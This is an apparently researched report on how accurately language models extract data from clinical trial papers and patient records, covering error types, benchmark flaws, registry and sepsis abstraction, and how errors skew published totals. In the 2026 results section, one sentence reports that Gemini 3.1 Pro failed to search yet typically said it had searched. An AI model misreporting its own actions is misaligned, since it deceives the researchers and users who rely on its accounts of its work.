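The Claude group's two-point lead in accuracy is less certain than its reported confidence interval suggests. Gartlehner and colleagues give a 95% interval of 90.4% to 91.6% for the group's accuracy, which matches the standard formula for 9,341 independent values (1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 9,341) is 0.6 points). But the values aren't independent, because errors cluster in difficult reviews. In early results that Gartlehner presented in 2024, the human-only group got 6.5% of elements wrong in a review about preventing mental illness in young people and 15.4% wrong in a review about care for the bereaved. The Claude group got 5.5% and 13.6% wrong. Error rates varied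 far more by topic than by method, and the study covered only six topics, so the true interval must be wider.

The team's claims also became more modest between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model "can improve accuracy" and save time. The journal version says that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative to human-only extraction.

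The median time saved was 41 minutes per study, a larger improvement than the gain in accuracy, although the team found it hard to track time consistently. In the two reviews with early results, the median time fell from 142 minutes to 95.

The Claude version changed during the study, from 2.1 to 3 Opus and then 3.5 Sonnet. The published totals combine all three, so they don't show whether the newer versions did better. They also don't separate Claude's contribution from the checker's. The comparison method was one person checking another's work, which is less demanding than the independent double extraction that Cochrane requires for outcome data.

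In some disagreements, neither group was wrong. In one case, one group extracted results for everyone assigned to a treatment, while the other extracted them only for those who followed the treatment plan. Both sets of numbers were in the paper, and the definition of the data element did not specify which to use.

### Values that models leave out

Omissions are an even bigger problem when nobody checks the model's work. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested three models on 58 trials from six published meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate. The trials covered high blood pressure, diabetes and bone conditions. Two trained staff checked the reference answers, which came from the trial papers. Gemini graded the models' output and agreed with human graders on 96% of the 900 fields they also graded.

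The team tried a general prompt that would suit any medical topic and a prompt tailored to each meta-analysis. The table shows how much of the required information each model found with the general prompt, then with the tailored one.

| Recall (sensitivity) | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical results | 21% → 38% | 45% → 76% | 39% → 70% |
| Risk of bias | 73% → 73% | 70% → 73% | 76% → 78% |
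| Study information | 52% → 76% | 63% → 81% | 75% → 84% |

"Risk of bias" covers questions such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Papers usually describe this in standard terms such as "blinded", which may be why the tailored prompts made little difference.

The values the models did return were much more reliable, with a precision of 75% to 95%. Omissions made up 87.8% of all errors. Another 10.3% were wrong values, such as a control group of 32 people when the right number was 17. The rest were vague answers and wrong units.

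Tailored prompts raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points and lowered precision by less than one point. Combining the output of all three models raised recall by 5.9 points, and asking each model to review its own work raised it by only 1.8.

Part of the gain from tailoring the prompts comes from the design of the test. The reference answers included only the outcomes that each meta-analysis had used, and the tailored prompts named those outcomes. With the general prompt, a model had to guess which of a trial's many measurements the testers wanted. A human extractor would have had the review's protocol, so the tailored prompts give a fairer measure of what the models could do.

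Li and colleagues use these results to propose three levels of automation:

- **Achievable now:** study information, such as a trial's location and participants. A team could accept the model's values and glance at those marked as doubtful. The target is a recall of at least 80% and a precision of at least 90%.
- **Challenging but automatable:** risk of bias. The model suggests an answer and finds the supporting passage, and a reviewer makes the judgement. The targets are 85% and 95%.
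- **Human judgement essential:** statistical results. The model can find the numbers, but a person has to verify the main ones against the paper. The targets are 90% and 95%.

On average, no model met both targets in any category, even for the information supposedly achievable now. Grok-3 came closest on that information, with a recall of 84% and a precision of 89%. The levels are more useful as a guide to how much harm an error could do. Even with better models, a wrong trial location will rarely change a review's conclusion, whereas a wrong effect size will go directly into the pooled estimate.

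*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, the 2026 health economics case study, found a different order of difficulty. Accuracy was lowest for study characteristics, at 62.8%, and highest for patients' use of health care, at 84.2%. Cost figures had the most incorrect values, at 25.4%. A team therefore can't assume that descriptive fields will be easy to extract from its own documents.

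### Values that models fill in

Kataoka and colleagues had nearly the opposite problem, with wrong values much more common than omissions. They developed their fully automated extraction system with GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) on trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. The system returned a value for 97.1% of the fields that people had filled in, but the value was right for only 74.4%.

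They then tried GPT-4o on the ten psoriasis trials. When it had to extract everything at once, it was 84.4% accurate and found the number of people analysed in only two trials. When it extracted four fields at a time and looked again for any value it had not found, its accuracy rose to 96.3%, the same as Claude 2's, and it found the number analysed in nine trials.

The same change made the results much worse on the insomnia trials. Accuracy on numeric fields fell from 72.3% to 54.9% because specificity fell from 70.4% to 2.8%, meaning the model almost always supplied a value when there was none to extract. This did little harm in the psoriasis trials, which reported nearly everything on the list. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found a similar weakness in GPT-4o. Overall, 92.4% of its answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were false, but false answers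 were more common when the source paper did not report the item.

An agency that tests a model only on complete documents could easily miss this problem. Its test set should include about the same proportion of documents with gaps as the agency sees in practice.

Kataoka and colleagues also tested both models on five insomnia trials from a newer search. GPT-4o was 61.6% accurate, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, was 75.3% accurate. Both did better on text than on numbers, with o3 scoring 81.7% on text and 74.2% on numbers. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since a number had to match exactly while two people judged whether a text answer had the right meaning. The team concluded that the system could help a human reviewer extract text but could not replace people for extracting numbers.

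Extraction errors can be concentrated in a few fields. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, published in February 2025, Claude made 98 errors in 1,873 items, 79 of them in numbers of participants. In 61 cases it failed to infer something that a trial report only implied, and in the other 37 it missed something stated outright. A reviewer could have caught most of the errors by checking the participant numbers. Claude took 89 seconds per trial, while a person took 15 to 20 minutes.

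### Tests of Elicit

Elicit is a commercial tool that uses language models to find papers and extract data from them. Its maker had reported that the tool was 13% to 26% more accurate than trained research staff. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found no full independent test of this claim, so they ran one in August and September 2024. They compared Elicit's output for 20 trials with summaries that health researchers had written for a nursing website.

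| Elicit's answer, compared with the human one | Share of 140 answers |
|---|---|
| Correct, with more information | 29.3% |
| Equal | 20.7% |
| Partly equal, with important information missing | 45.7% |
| Different or wrong | 4.3% |

Elicit gave more detail on study design in all 20 trials, and these made up nearly half of the answers with more information. The extra detail in such answers was not always relevant. On treatment effects, 19 of the 20 answers were incomplete. Elicit could not read figures at the time. The company has since added features, including extraction from tables.

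Glaucoma researchers got worse results. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, published in September 2025, Elicit gave accurate answers to 51.4% of 1,274 questions. Another 13.7% of the answers were correct but too vague, 22.4% were missing and 12.5% were wrong. ChatPDF, a tool for asking questions about documents, was accurate 60.3% of the time.

Elicit cites a far higher figure of 99.4% accuracy, from an evaluation by the German organisation VDI/VDE in which 1,502 extractions were correct and nine were incorrect. That calculation has no category for missing values, but this difference in scoring explains only part of the gap, because 16% of Elicit's answers in the glaucoma study were wrong even without the missing answers.

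Elicit also cites a randomised noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. The company reports that Elicit's rate of invented values was 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching that of experienced human reviewers. Its announcement calls the trial a preprint but doesn't name the people who ran it or show whether the trial was independent. The result is plausible, since both groups in the six live reviews returned about 1% wrong values. But a rate of invented values doesn't measure omissions, which were the main problem in those reviews.

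### Getting the text out of the PDF

A model can extract only the text it receives, and most papers arrive as PDF files, which store the position of each character on the page but often not the order of the columns or the structure of the tables. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024), Claude 2 could open PDFs itself and was 96.3% accurate. GPT-4 needed another company's plug-in and was 68.8% accurate, mostly because of errors by the plug-in. When both models received selected passages as plain text, Claude 2 extracted 98.7% of the elements correctly and GPT-4 extracted all of them correctly.

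Reported accuracy can also leave out conversion failures. Kataoka and colleagues used an Adobe program to separate text, tables and figures, and it could not extract the text of eight long trial reports. When they validated their system, they left out trials whose text they could not recover. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* likewise excluded scans that were too poor to convert. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of language models, but an agency with many old scans can expect lower accuracy than such studies report.

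*Automating Data Extraction from Scientific Literature and General PDF Files*, by Moreira-Filho, Ranganath and colleagues, describes a workflow that lets users choose how to read the file. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a US government research agency, built the workflow and shares it on its website. Toxicologists need structured data from published studies to assess whether chemicals are safe, and extracting it by hand takes too long to meet the demand. The workflow runs in KNIME, a program in which people without programming skills can build data pipelines.

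In text mode, conventional software extracts the text and tables and passes them to a language model. In image mode, a model that can interpret pictures reads the pages directly, which helps with charts and unusual layouts. Accuracy was 81.1% for scientific papers in text mode and up to 98.5% for general PDF files in image mode. These figures come from different kinds of documents, so they don't show that image mode is better. The published abstract does not name the models. Extraction at 81% accuracy could still save toxicologists time if they check the results, but that is well below either group's accuracy in the six live reviews.

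### Faulty answer keys and familiar papers

Mistakes in the reference answers usually make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model is right on 95% of values and the human answers are right on 89%, as in the six live reviews. If their mistakes are unrelated and they never give the same wrong answer, the two will agree on 0.95 × 0.89, or about 85% of values. A tester who treated the human answers as perfect would report an error rate of about 15%, three times the true rate of 5%.

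Some answer keys contain values that are not in the paper, so a model cannot extract them from it. For example, Kataoka and colleagues' reference data for the insomnia trials included numbers that the reviewers had obtained by writing to the original researchers.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) uses agreement between language models to look for faulty answers. When asked whether a paper extended an existing model of disease spread, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 agreed with each other 87.1% of the time, but GPT-4.1 agreed with the human answers only 77.6% of the time and GPT-5.0 only 80.0%. In some of the cases where the two models agreed with each other but not with the human answer, the human answer may have been wrong, but two models from the same company could also make the same mistake.

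The six live reviews used adjudication, in which someone reads the paper when two answers differ. This corrects many errors in the answer key, but it misses any case where both groups make the same mistake.

A model may also score too high if its training data included the trial papers and the review's tables of extracted values, because it might recall an answer instead of finding it. Gartlehner warns that nobody knows how large this effect is. The risk is hard to avoid when testers use finished reviews. For example, *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, a 2025 test of Elicit and ChatGPT, used only human answers that had already appeared in journals.

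Kataoka and colleagues argue that their main test avoided the problem because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and the insomnia review came out in January 2024. The model could not have learned from the finished review, but it may have seen the trials themselves, many of which must have been public for years. GPT-4o was less accurate on the five newer trials, as one would expect if familiarity had helped it before. This is weak evidence, though, because five trials could easily be harder than average. The problem is less likely to affect the live reviews, since their tables did not exist when the model was trained.

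### Results from 2026

Many extraction studies take so long to publish that the models they tested are already out of date. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* came out in April 2026 but tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in the first half of 2024.

The disease-spread study from August 2026 used somewhat newer models. GPT-4.1 matched the human answers on 78.0% of items per paper on average, and GPT-5.0 on 81.7%. The models had no worked examples, and did better on questions with one permitted answer than on those with several. GPT-5.0 was a year old by then, so neither figure measures the best models of late 2026. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 on the same five insomnia trials suggests that newer models would do better, although o3's training data ran until June 2024 and could have included some of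 those papers.

Other recent evaluations report higher accuracy but do not name a model in their abstracts. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (2026), presented at a conference in November, found 95.6% accuracy in a comparison with Cochrane reviews. Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenExtract* that their free tool had precision and recall above 80% on a review of digital health. An agency can't tell from these figures whether the model it plans to use would do as well.

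*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a preprint on a two-year research programme, covers far more data, with 51,352 extracted values. Accuracy was 98% to 100%, but completeness ranged from 85% to 98%. The AI systems left out more when a study had many subgroups, a lot of data or results that were not statistically significant. Omitting non-significant results is worrying because a review that loses mainly those results will make treatments look better than they are.

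Models can also change while researchers are testing them, as Claude did in the live reviews. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models, mostly through their websites. Gemini 3.0 Pro had been good at searching and writing its own prompts. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistently failed to search but typically reported that it had searched.

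Choosing the best model may matter less than defining the fields to extract well. *EviStreams* (2026) presents a free platform on which reviewers define each field, test the definitions on a few papers and revise them before the full extraction. Two reviewers then check the extracted values without seeing each other's decisions. In tests on four sets of clinical papers with models from three leading families, the field definitions affected extraction quality far more than the choice of model.

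Li and colleagues' results only partly agree. Tailored prompts helped every model, but even with them, GPT-4o-mini found half as many of the statistical results as Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model, so the gap between the leading models is probably narrower. A team that has already chosen a capable model would probably gain more from deciding details such as which participants to count than from switching models. Clear definitions would help human extractors too, since vague ones also caused disagreements in the live reviews.

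## How accurate is abstraction from clinical records?

Vague definitions cause even more trouble in clinical abstraction, where trained staff enter defined facts from patient records into a registry or research database. Unlike a trial report, which is one finished document, a patient record grows for months as many people add to it. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) studied cancer patients at a North Carolina health system who had a median of 202 clinical reports each. US hospital registrars spend several hours on each case, and combined state data can take up to three years to reach researchers.

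The documents in a patient's record often disagree. A radiologist may measure a tumour at 3.1 cm on a scan, and a pathologist may measure it at 2.4 cm after surgery. Doctors copy text from one note to the next, so "biopsy booked" can stay in the record after the result has arrived. If no note mentions that a cancer has spread, the abstractor has to decide whether it hadn't spread or nobody had checked.

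### One record, two abstractors

An invented lung cancer record shows how two trained people can reach different answers.

| Date | Document | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | CT scan | "3.1 cm mass in right upper lobe" |
| 9 March | Clinic note | "Probable lung cancer. Biopsy booked." |
| 17 March | Pathology report | "Adenocarcinoma" |
| 24 March | Clinic note | "Probable lung cancer. Biopsy booked. Discussed surgery." |

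The US registry standard defines the date of diagnosis as the date when a recognised medical practitioner first diagnosed the tumour, "whether clinically or microscopically confirmed". One abstractor enters 9 March, because a doctor had named the disease by then. The other thinks "probable" does not count as a diagnosis and enters 17 March. A coding manual can settle this with a rule about such words, but only if both abstractors know and apply it. The record also doesn't mention whether the cancer had spread, so one may enter "no" and the other "unknown". A model could also wrongly take the copied sentence of 24 March as evidence that the biopsy had not yet happened.

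Simple agreement rates can hide such differences when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two abstractors judge whether the cancer had spread in 100 patients.

| | Second abstractor: spread | Second abstractor: no spread |
|---|---|---|
| **First abstractor: spread** | 5 | 5 |
| **First abstractor: no spread** | 5 | 85 |

The two abstractors agree on 90% of patients. But each answers "no spread" 90% of the time, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure Webb used for pairs of models, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. It is low because the abstractors agree on only five of the 15 patients whom at least one of them puts in the "spread" group.

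How often human abstractors agree with each other depends heavily on the task. Two abstractors at Johns Hopkins Hospital who each read the same 33 pathology reports agreed on everything (kappa = 1.0). Judgements that draw on a whole hospital stay are much less consistent, as hospitals have found with the sepsis measure described below.

### Prostate scans in San Francisco

Models do well when all the facts are in one short report. The urology department at the University of California, San Francisco keeps a research database that includes 7,000 prostate cancer patients treated over 20 years. Staff enter the data by hand and have fallen behind. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* (Carlisle, Pace and colleagues, January 2026) describes a program that takes over part of this work.

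The program fetches a report from the database and puts it into a stored prompt that describes 16 fields, such as prostate volume and the radiologist's rating of how suspicious a lesion looks. It sends the prompt to GPT-4 on the university's secure service, checks that the answer fits the schema and writes the values back to the database. If a request fails, the program tries again up to five times. The prompts are stored in a database table, so staff can add other types of document without changing the code. The test covered only prostate MRI reports, and the program processed 1,800 of them in 4.45 hours at $0.009 each, or about $16.

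Carlisle and colleagues report a completion rate of 100%, meaning that the model returned a result for every report. They chose not to measure accuracy again and relied on two earlier tests by the same group. For the larger test, *Generative artificial intelligence for automated unstructured MRI data extraction* (Pace, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's answers for 424 reports with data that people had abstracted.

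| Field | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PSA density (a blood marker relative to prostate volume) | 98.3% |
| TNM stage (the tumour's extent, nearby lymph nodes and distant spread) | 98.1% |
| Growth beyond the edge of the prostate | 97.4% |
| Mean of all fields | 97.2% |
| Weakest field | 87.7% |

If the mean accuracy of 97.2% held in the later run, about 800 of its 28,800 values were wrong. The least accurate field would be wrong in about one report in eight. Pace and colleagues also ran each prompt five times, and the answers varied by 0.14% to 3.61% depending on the field. Carlisle and colleagues still want people to check critical values.

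Open-weight models can do similar work. *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models* (Di Palma, Darvizeh and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 250 prostate MRI exams from an Italian centre and compared their output with one experienced radiologist's annotations. The models' average scores ranged from 96.0% to 98.6%.

### Moving colonoscopy dates to a new system

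Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used a model when it moved patient data to a new system. After a colonoscopy, a doctor recommends when the patient should return, perhaps in three years or ten. The hospital's old system held many of these recommendations only as free text. Under the original plan for the move, more than 70% of the return intervals would have been set to default values longer than the patient needed, according to Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow*.

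The team converted scanned reports to text and had GPT-4 Turbo extract the interval, its unit and the type of document it came from. Processing 118,181 patients took about nine hours and cost $12,345, two thirds of it for converting the scans. People would have needed about 29,500 hours at 15 minutes per record.

An early test on 100 patients found no errors, but on a harder set of 20 cases the original model, GPT-4, recorded a recommendation to return at age 45 as an interval of 45 years. The team switched to GPT-4 Turbo, revised the prompt, and tested it on 326 new notes. Two clinicians had coded these notes independently, with a kappa of 0.985, and then resolved their differences. The model's F1 score was 0.89. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are. In one error, the model returned three months as the colonoscopy interval from a letter that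 recommended a clinic visit in three months and a liver scan every six months, but no colonoscopy.

Nobody could read all 118,181 records, so the team looked for values that made no sense. Listing every distinct value in a field exposed errors that occurred about once in 1,000 records. Plotting patients' ages against their intervals exposed errors that occurred about once in 10,000, such as a calendar year misread as a number of years. These checks would not catch a plausible mistake, such as five years instead of three. Each uploaded value had a comment with its source and date and a request to confirm it, so for most patients it was up to the doctor who next opened the record to check the value against the source. The hospital collected little data on accuracy after the launch.

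An imperfect model was probably much better for this job than the default values it replaced. The projected benefit, up to 6,092 fewer cases of colorectal cancer, is less certain because it comes from published models of the disease rather than from following these patients.

### Whole records for a cancer registry

Accuracy falls when the model has to combine many documents. Fuchs and colleagues gave five models the records of 5,939 patients across seven types of cancer, and compared the models' output for eight fields with the entries that certified specialists had made in the hospital's cancer registry. The models received definitions and coding instructions but no worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall.

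| What the best models extracted | Result |
|---|---|
| Stage, grade and side of the body | F1 about 0.80 |
| Site of the tumour, and lymph nodes examined and found positive | F1 about 0.77 |
| Exact dates of diagnosis and first treatment | About 55% correct |
| The same dates, allowing 30 days either way | About 85% correct |

The long lists of permitted codes made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Dates were the main weakness, partly because they often appear in a document's header rather than its text. Fuchs and colleagues suggest showing registrars likely dates to review instead of filling them in automatically.

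The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B came close to Claude on several fields at about a forty-fifth of the cost, but about a quarter of its attempts to return data in the required format failed until the team changed the method. When a record had too little information, the larger models tended to leave the field blank, while the two weakest, Gemma 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, were more likely to guess. The scoring counted blanks as errors, though a registrar would probably prefer them to guesses.

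The test was easier than live registry work in one respect. To keep the prompts short, the team selected documents dated from 60 days before the registry's date of diagnosis to a year after it, and a new patient has no such date yet. The team also included only patients diagnosed and treated within the one health system, so their records should have been complete.

The results don't show how a second registrar would have scored on the same records. In the invented lung cancer case, a model that chose 17 March would be marked wrong if the registry had 9 March, but a second registrar might also have chosen 17 March. The registry can also be mistaken. In a different abstraction study, *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, the model found an outcome that the human reviewers missed.

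Results are much better for single pathology reports. In *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues (2026) tested Brim Analytics, a commercial product running GPT-4.1 mini, on 330 pancreatic cancer reports from Johns Hopkins. It averaged 96.7% accuracy across seven fields, measured against a trained specialist's coding. The team had refined the instructions on 150 other reports, raising accuracy on those from 85.9% to 92.1%. The 330 test reports may have been easier, since a system normally does worse on material its developers haven't seen.

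A single report can still be difficult, and accuracy can then depend heavily on the model. *SIFTING* (2026) presents a system that works out the stage of a lung tumour from radiology reports and links each conclusion to its source. The system was 90% accurate with a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, while models given the whole task in a single prompt ranged from 55% to 92%.

### Sepsis and public quality reporting

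US hospitals report to Medicare, the federal health insurer, on how they treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The measure, SEP-1, has 63 steps and affects hospital payments. An abstractor has to determine when sepsis began and whether staff gave each treatment in time. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes some of these decisions as subjective and puts average hospital compliance at about 49%.

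Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) say in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* that manual SEP-1 abstraction is costly and that reviewers agree poorly with one another. Their hospital system, at the University of California, San Diego, recently replaced an outside contractor's record reviews with a process that combines AI and human checks. Medicare requires only 20 cases a month from the system, so the team tested whether a model could assess every emergency patient with sepsis soon enough for doctors to learn from the results.

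The trial ran from December 2024 to July 2025 and covered 66 doctors and 301 patients in two emergency departments. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, assessed each case three times, and the system took the majority answer. Doctors who received feedback promptly met the measure for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% for the other doctors. Much of the difference came from a requirement to give a set amount of fluid, which doctors can also meet by documenting a good reason to give less. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, so the feedback may have improved documentation more than care.

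The model and expert reviewers agreed on 92% of cases. About 78% of patients met the measure, so a program that always answered "met" would have agreed with the experts about 78% of the time. If the model passed about the same share of patients as the experts did, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.77. Even this is probably too high, because the three reviewers were checking the system's answers and may have deferred to them, and the team kept improving the system during the trial.

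Llama 3.1 8B was one of the two weakest models in the North Carolina study. It may have done better in San Diego because the team divided the measure into specific tasks with tested prompts, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Listing symptoms may be easier for models than applying a 63-step rule. Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025), in *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, used language models to extract symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infections. They found accuracy comparable to that of physicians who reviewed the records by hand.

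### Flatiron's comparison with a second abstractor

Flatiron Health, which builds research datasets from cancer records, has published a validation method called VALID that takes human disagreement into account (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*). It compares each field with expert abstraction, checks for implausible or contradictory values, and tests whether an analysis of the model's data gives results similar to those from human-abstracted data or an outside source.

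In the first of these checks, two people abstract the same record. In a study of cancer progression, Flatiron Health scored both the model and one expert against a second expert's answers. If, hypothetically, the model matched the second expert on 86% of dates and the first expert did so on 88%, the model would be only two points behind a trained person, but reporting the 86% alone would make it look much worse.

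Flatiron staff presented results for prostate cancer at two conferences in 2026. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World* (Ward, Qian and colleagues) covered US records, and *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model (LLM)-/Machine Learning (ML)-Extracted* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues) covered UK records.

| | US | UK |
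|---|---|---|
| Patients in the dataset | 373,524 | 13,901 |
| Patients whom two people abstracted | 349 to 500 per test set | 587 |
| Model's F1 below abstractors', first diagnosis and date | 2.10% | Within 2.6 points |
| Model's F1 below abstractors', spread and date | 2.11% | Within 2.3 points |

These gaps are small, but the abstracts don't give the scores, so a two-point gap could separate 95 from 97 or 70 from 72. The UK comparison counted a date as correct if it was within 30 days, a tolerance that raised accuracy by about 30 points in North Carolina. Neither abstract names the model.

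The tolerance allowed for dates matters for some uses. Flatiron Health warns in *Can you trust real world data extracted by a large language model* that a date only a few days off can put events in the wrong order, even when the field scores well overall. A treatment might then appear to start before the diagnosis.

The second check is meant to catch such problems. In the UK data, 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had surgery to remove the prostate, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. This difference is plausible because surgeons rarely remove the prostate once the cancer has spread. For the third check, Lhoste and colleagues compared their data with the national cancer registry. The cancer had spread by diagnosis in 18.6% of patients in the model's data and 16.4% of those in the registry. The two sources may cover different kinds of patients,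 so the gap doesn't measure the model's error, but it is large enough to need an explanation.

Flatiron has a commercial interest in the results. It says it developed VALID partly to assure clients about its data, and when a cancer informatics journal published the framework, Flatiron Health (2026) said it set a "methodological benchmark". Flatiron's staff designed the method, ran the tests and reported the results. The design is still sound, and other organisations could use it without relying on Flatiron's figures.

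### Where rules still do well

McPhaul and colleagues also ran the same 330 pancreatic reports through DeepPhe, an open-source system that finds cancer terms using written rules and a medical dictionary.

| Accuracy | Brim (GPT-4.1 mini) | DeepPhe (rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the tumour (T) | 96.4% | 83.6% |
| Nearby lymph nodes (N) | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Distant spread (M) | 99.7% | 91.5% |
| Narrative reports | 95.4% | 78.6% |
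| Reports with a fixed template | 98.9% | 96.7% |

The paper labels the last two rows as averages, but they match the error counts for tumour extent alone. On the 92 reports with a template, the rules made three errors and the model made one. On the 238 narrative reports, the rules made 51 and the model made 11. For lymph nodes, the rules made 12 errors and the model made 14, a difference too small to show a real advantage.

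The comparison gave the model an advantage, because the team had refined Brim's instructions on the hospital's own reports but ran DeepPhe with its default settings. A programmer with the same 150 practice reports could probably have fixed some of DeepPhe's errors, many of which overstated the extent of the tumour. Even so, an agency that receives only template reports would gain little accuracy from a language model, and could keep a system that produces the same result every time.

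Beth Israel's comparison had a similar weakness. Its rule-based program scored an F1 of 0.78 on the 326 notes, but the wide confidence intervals for the program (0.58 to 0.82) and the model (0.65 to 0.92) overlap. A larger comparison, of 21,172 patients, gives better evidence. The two methods agreed 96.1% of the time, and when they differed by more than six months, reviewers usually found that the model was right. The rules failed on phrases such as "repeat at age 50", reduced a range to a single number, or picked up the date of a clinic visit. More rules could handle some of these phrases.

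Mohapatra and colleagues say rules may be preferable for highly standardised documents when errors would do little harm, because they are cheaper and faster. Accuracy also depends on what is being extracted. *Automated Extraction of Fluoropyrimidine Treatment and Treatment-Related Toxicities from Clinical Notes* (2025) compared several methods of finding the side effects of a group of cancer drugs. A language model did best overall, but rules were competitive, particularly for heart valve problems. Older machine learning methods did poorly on heart failure, which notes often indicate only through signs such as swollen legs.

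A pipeline can also combine a language model with scripted rules. In *Large Language Model and Knowledge Graph-Driven AJCC Staging of Prostate Cancer*, GPT-4.1 extracts values from the pathology reports of 152 patients, and fixed rules then assign the stage. The official staging system is already a set of rules, so this second step doesn't require a model.

### Hospitals, note styles and patient groups

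Error rates vary by type of document. Brim's error rate for tumour extent was about four times as high on narrative reports as on templated ones, and DeepPhe's was more than six times as high. Hospitals adopted templates at different times, so a hospital with older or less structured reports could have worse data than another using the same system. *Can chatGPT-4o reliably standardize PSMA PET/CT and PET/MRI reports* found 79.8% accuracy on reports of prostate scans that combined PET with CT and 91.0% on those that combined it with MRI.

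Ambiguous wording also causes errors. In *Phenotyping Prostate Cancer in a National Health System Using Large Language Models*, Dykstra, Tsao and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o to extract 30 fields from reports at more than 130 Veterans Affairs facilities. The models counted tissue samples correctly in 98% of biopsy reports. But when they recorded from pelvic MRI reports that cancer had spread to lymph nodes or bone, they were right only 84% to 86% of the time, mainly because the radiologists' wording was ambiguous, and two abstractors might well disagree about it too.

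The data come from 130 facilities, but the confidence intervals for several fields imply test sets of about 100 reports, fewer than one per facility. That is too few to show that the method works everywhere. It could do badly at a few hospitals with unusual reports without changing the average much.

There is even less evidence on how accuracy differs between patient groups. VALID provides for separate accuracy figures by demographic group, but the two prostate cancer abstracts report none. The North Carolina study included 50 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. If a model were right for 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so only a very large difference from other groups would be detectable. The study also excluded people who had received some of their care elsewhere. Their records probably have more gaps, which may make a model less accurate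 on them.

Few studies test a system at a second site. McPhaul and colleagues applied Brim's pancreatic cancer instructions unchanged to 34 breast cancer reports from the same hospital. Brim's average accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.7%, while DeepPhe's fell from 90.5% to 83.3%. Brim's accuracy on distant spread fell from 99.7% to 88.2%, although that was only four errors. Beth Israel did not test its workflow elsewhere, and its old record system was unusual. Flatiron's UK study comes closest to a test of transfer, because it applied the company's approach in a different health system and compared some of the results with a national registry.

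A hospital that adopts one of these systems therefore needs to measure accuracy on its own records. If the true accuracy is about 95%, experts would have to abstract roughly 456 randomly chosen records to estimate it to within two percentage points (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02²). To get an equally precise figure for individual clinics or patient groups, they would need about that many records from each one.

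## What do extraction errors do to published figures?

A hospital can measure its model's accuracy to within two percentage points by having experts abstract 456 records, but it still won't know whether its published totals are right. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed cases, which lower a total, from false cases, which raise it.

### A more accurate model with a worse total

Suppose an agency uses a model to estimate what share of 10,000 award notices are for flood repairs, and the true share p is 5%. The model finds some of the true cases, depending on its sensitivity Se, and adds some false ones, depending on its specificity Sp. The share it reports is

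q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The agency then replaces model A with a newer model, B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| True cases found, out of 500 | 400 | 350 |
| False cases added | 95 | 19 |
| Reported share | 4.95% | 3.69% |
| Notices classified correctly | 98.05% | 98.31% |
| Reported cases that are real | 81% | 95% |

B makes fewer errors than A, but its errors distort the total more. A misses 100 notices and wrongly adds 95, so its total is only 5 too low, while B misses 150 and wrongly adds 19, so its total is 131 too low. If the agency switched from A to B between two annual releases, the published figure for flood repairs would fall by a quarter even if the actual figure hadn't changed. Running both models on the same notices would show the difference, but not which total was closer to the truth. An overall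 limit on errors, like the Census Bureau's 6%, would not prevent this, because both models are well within it.

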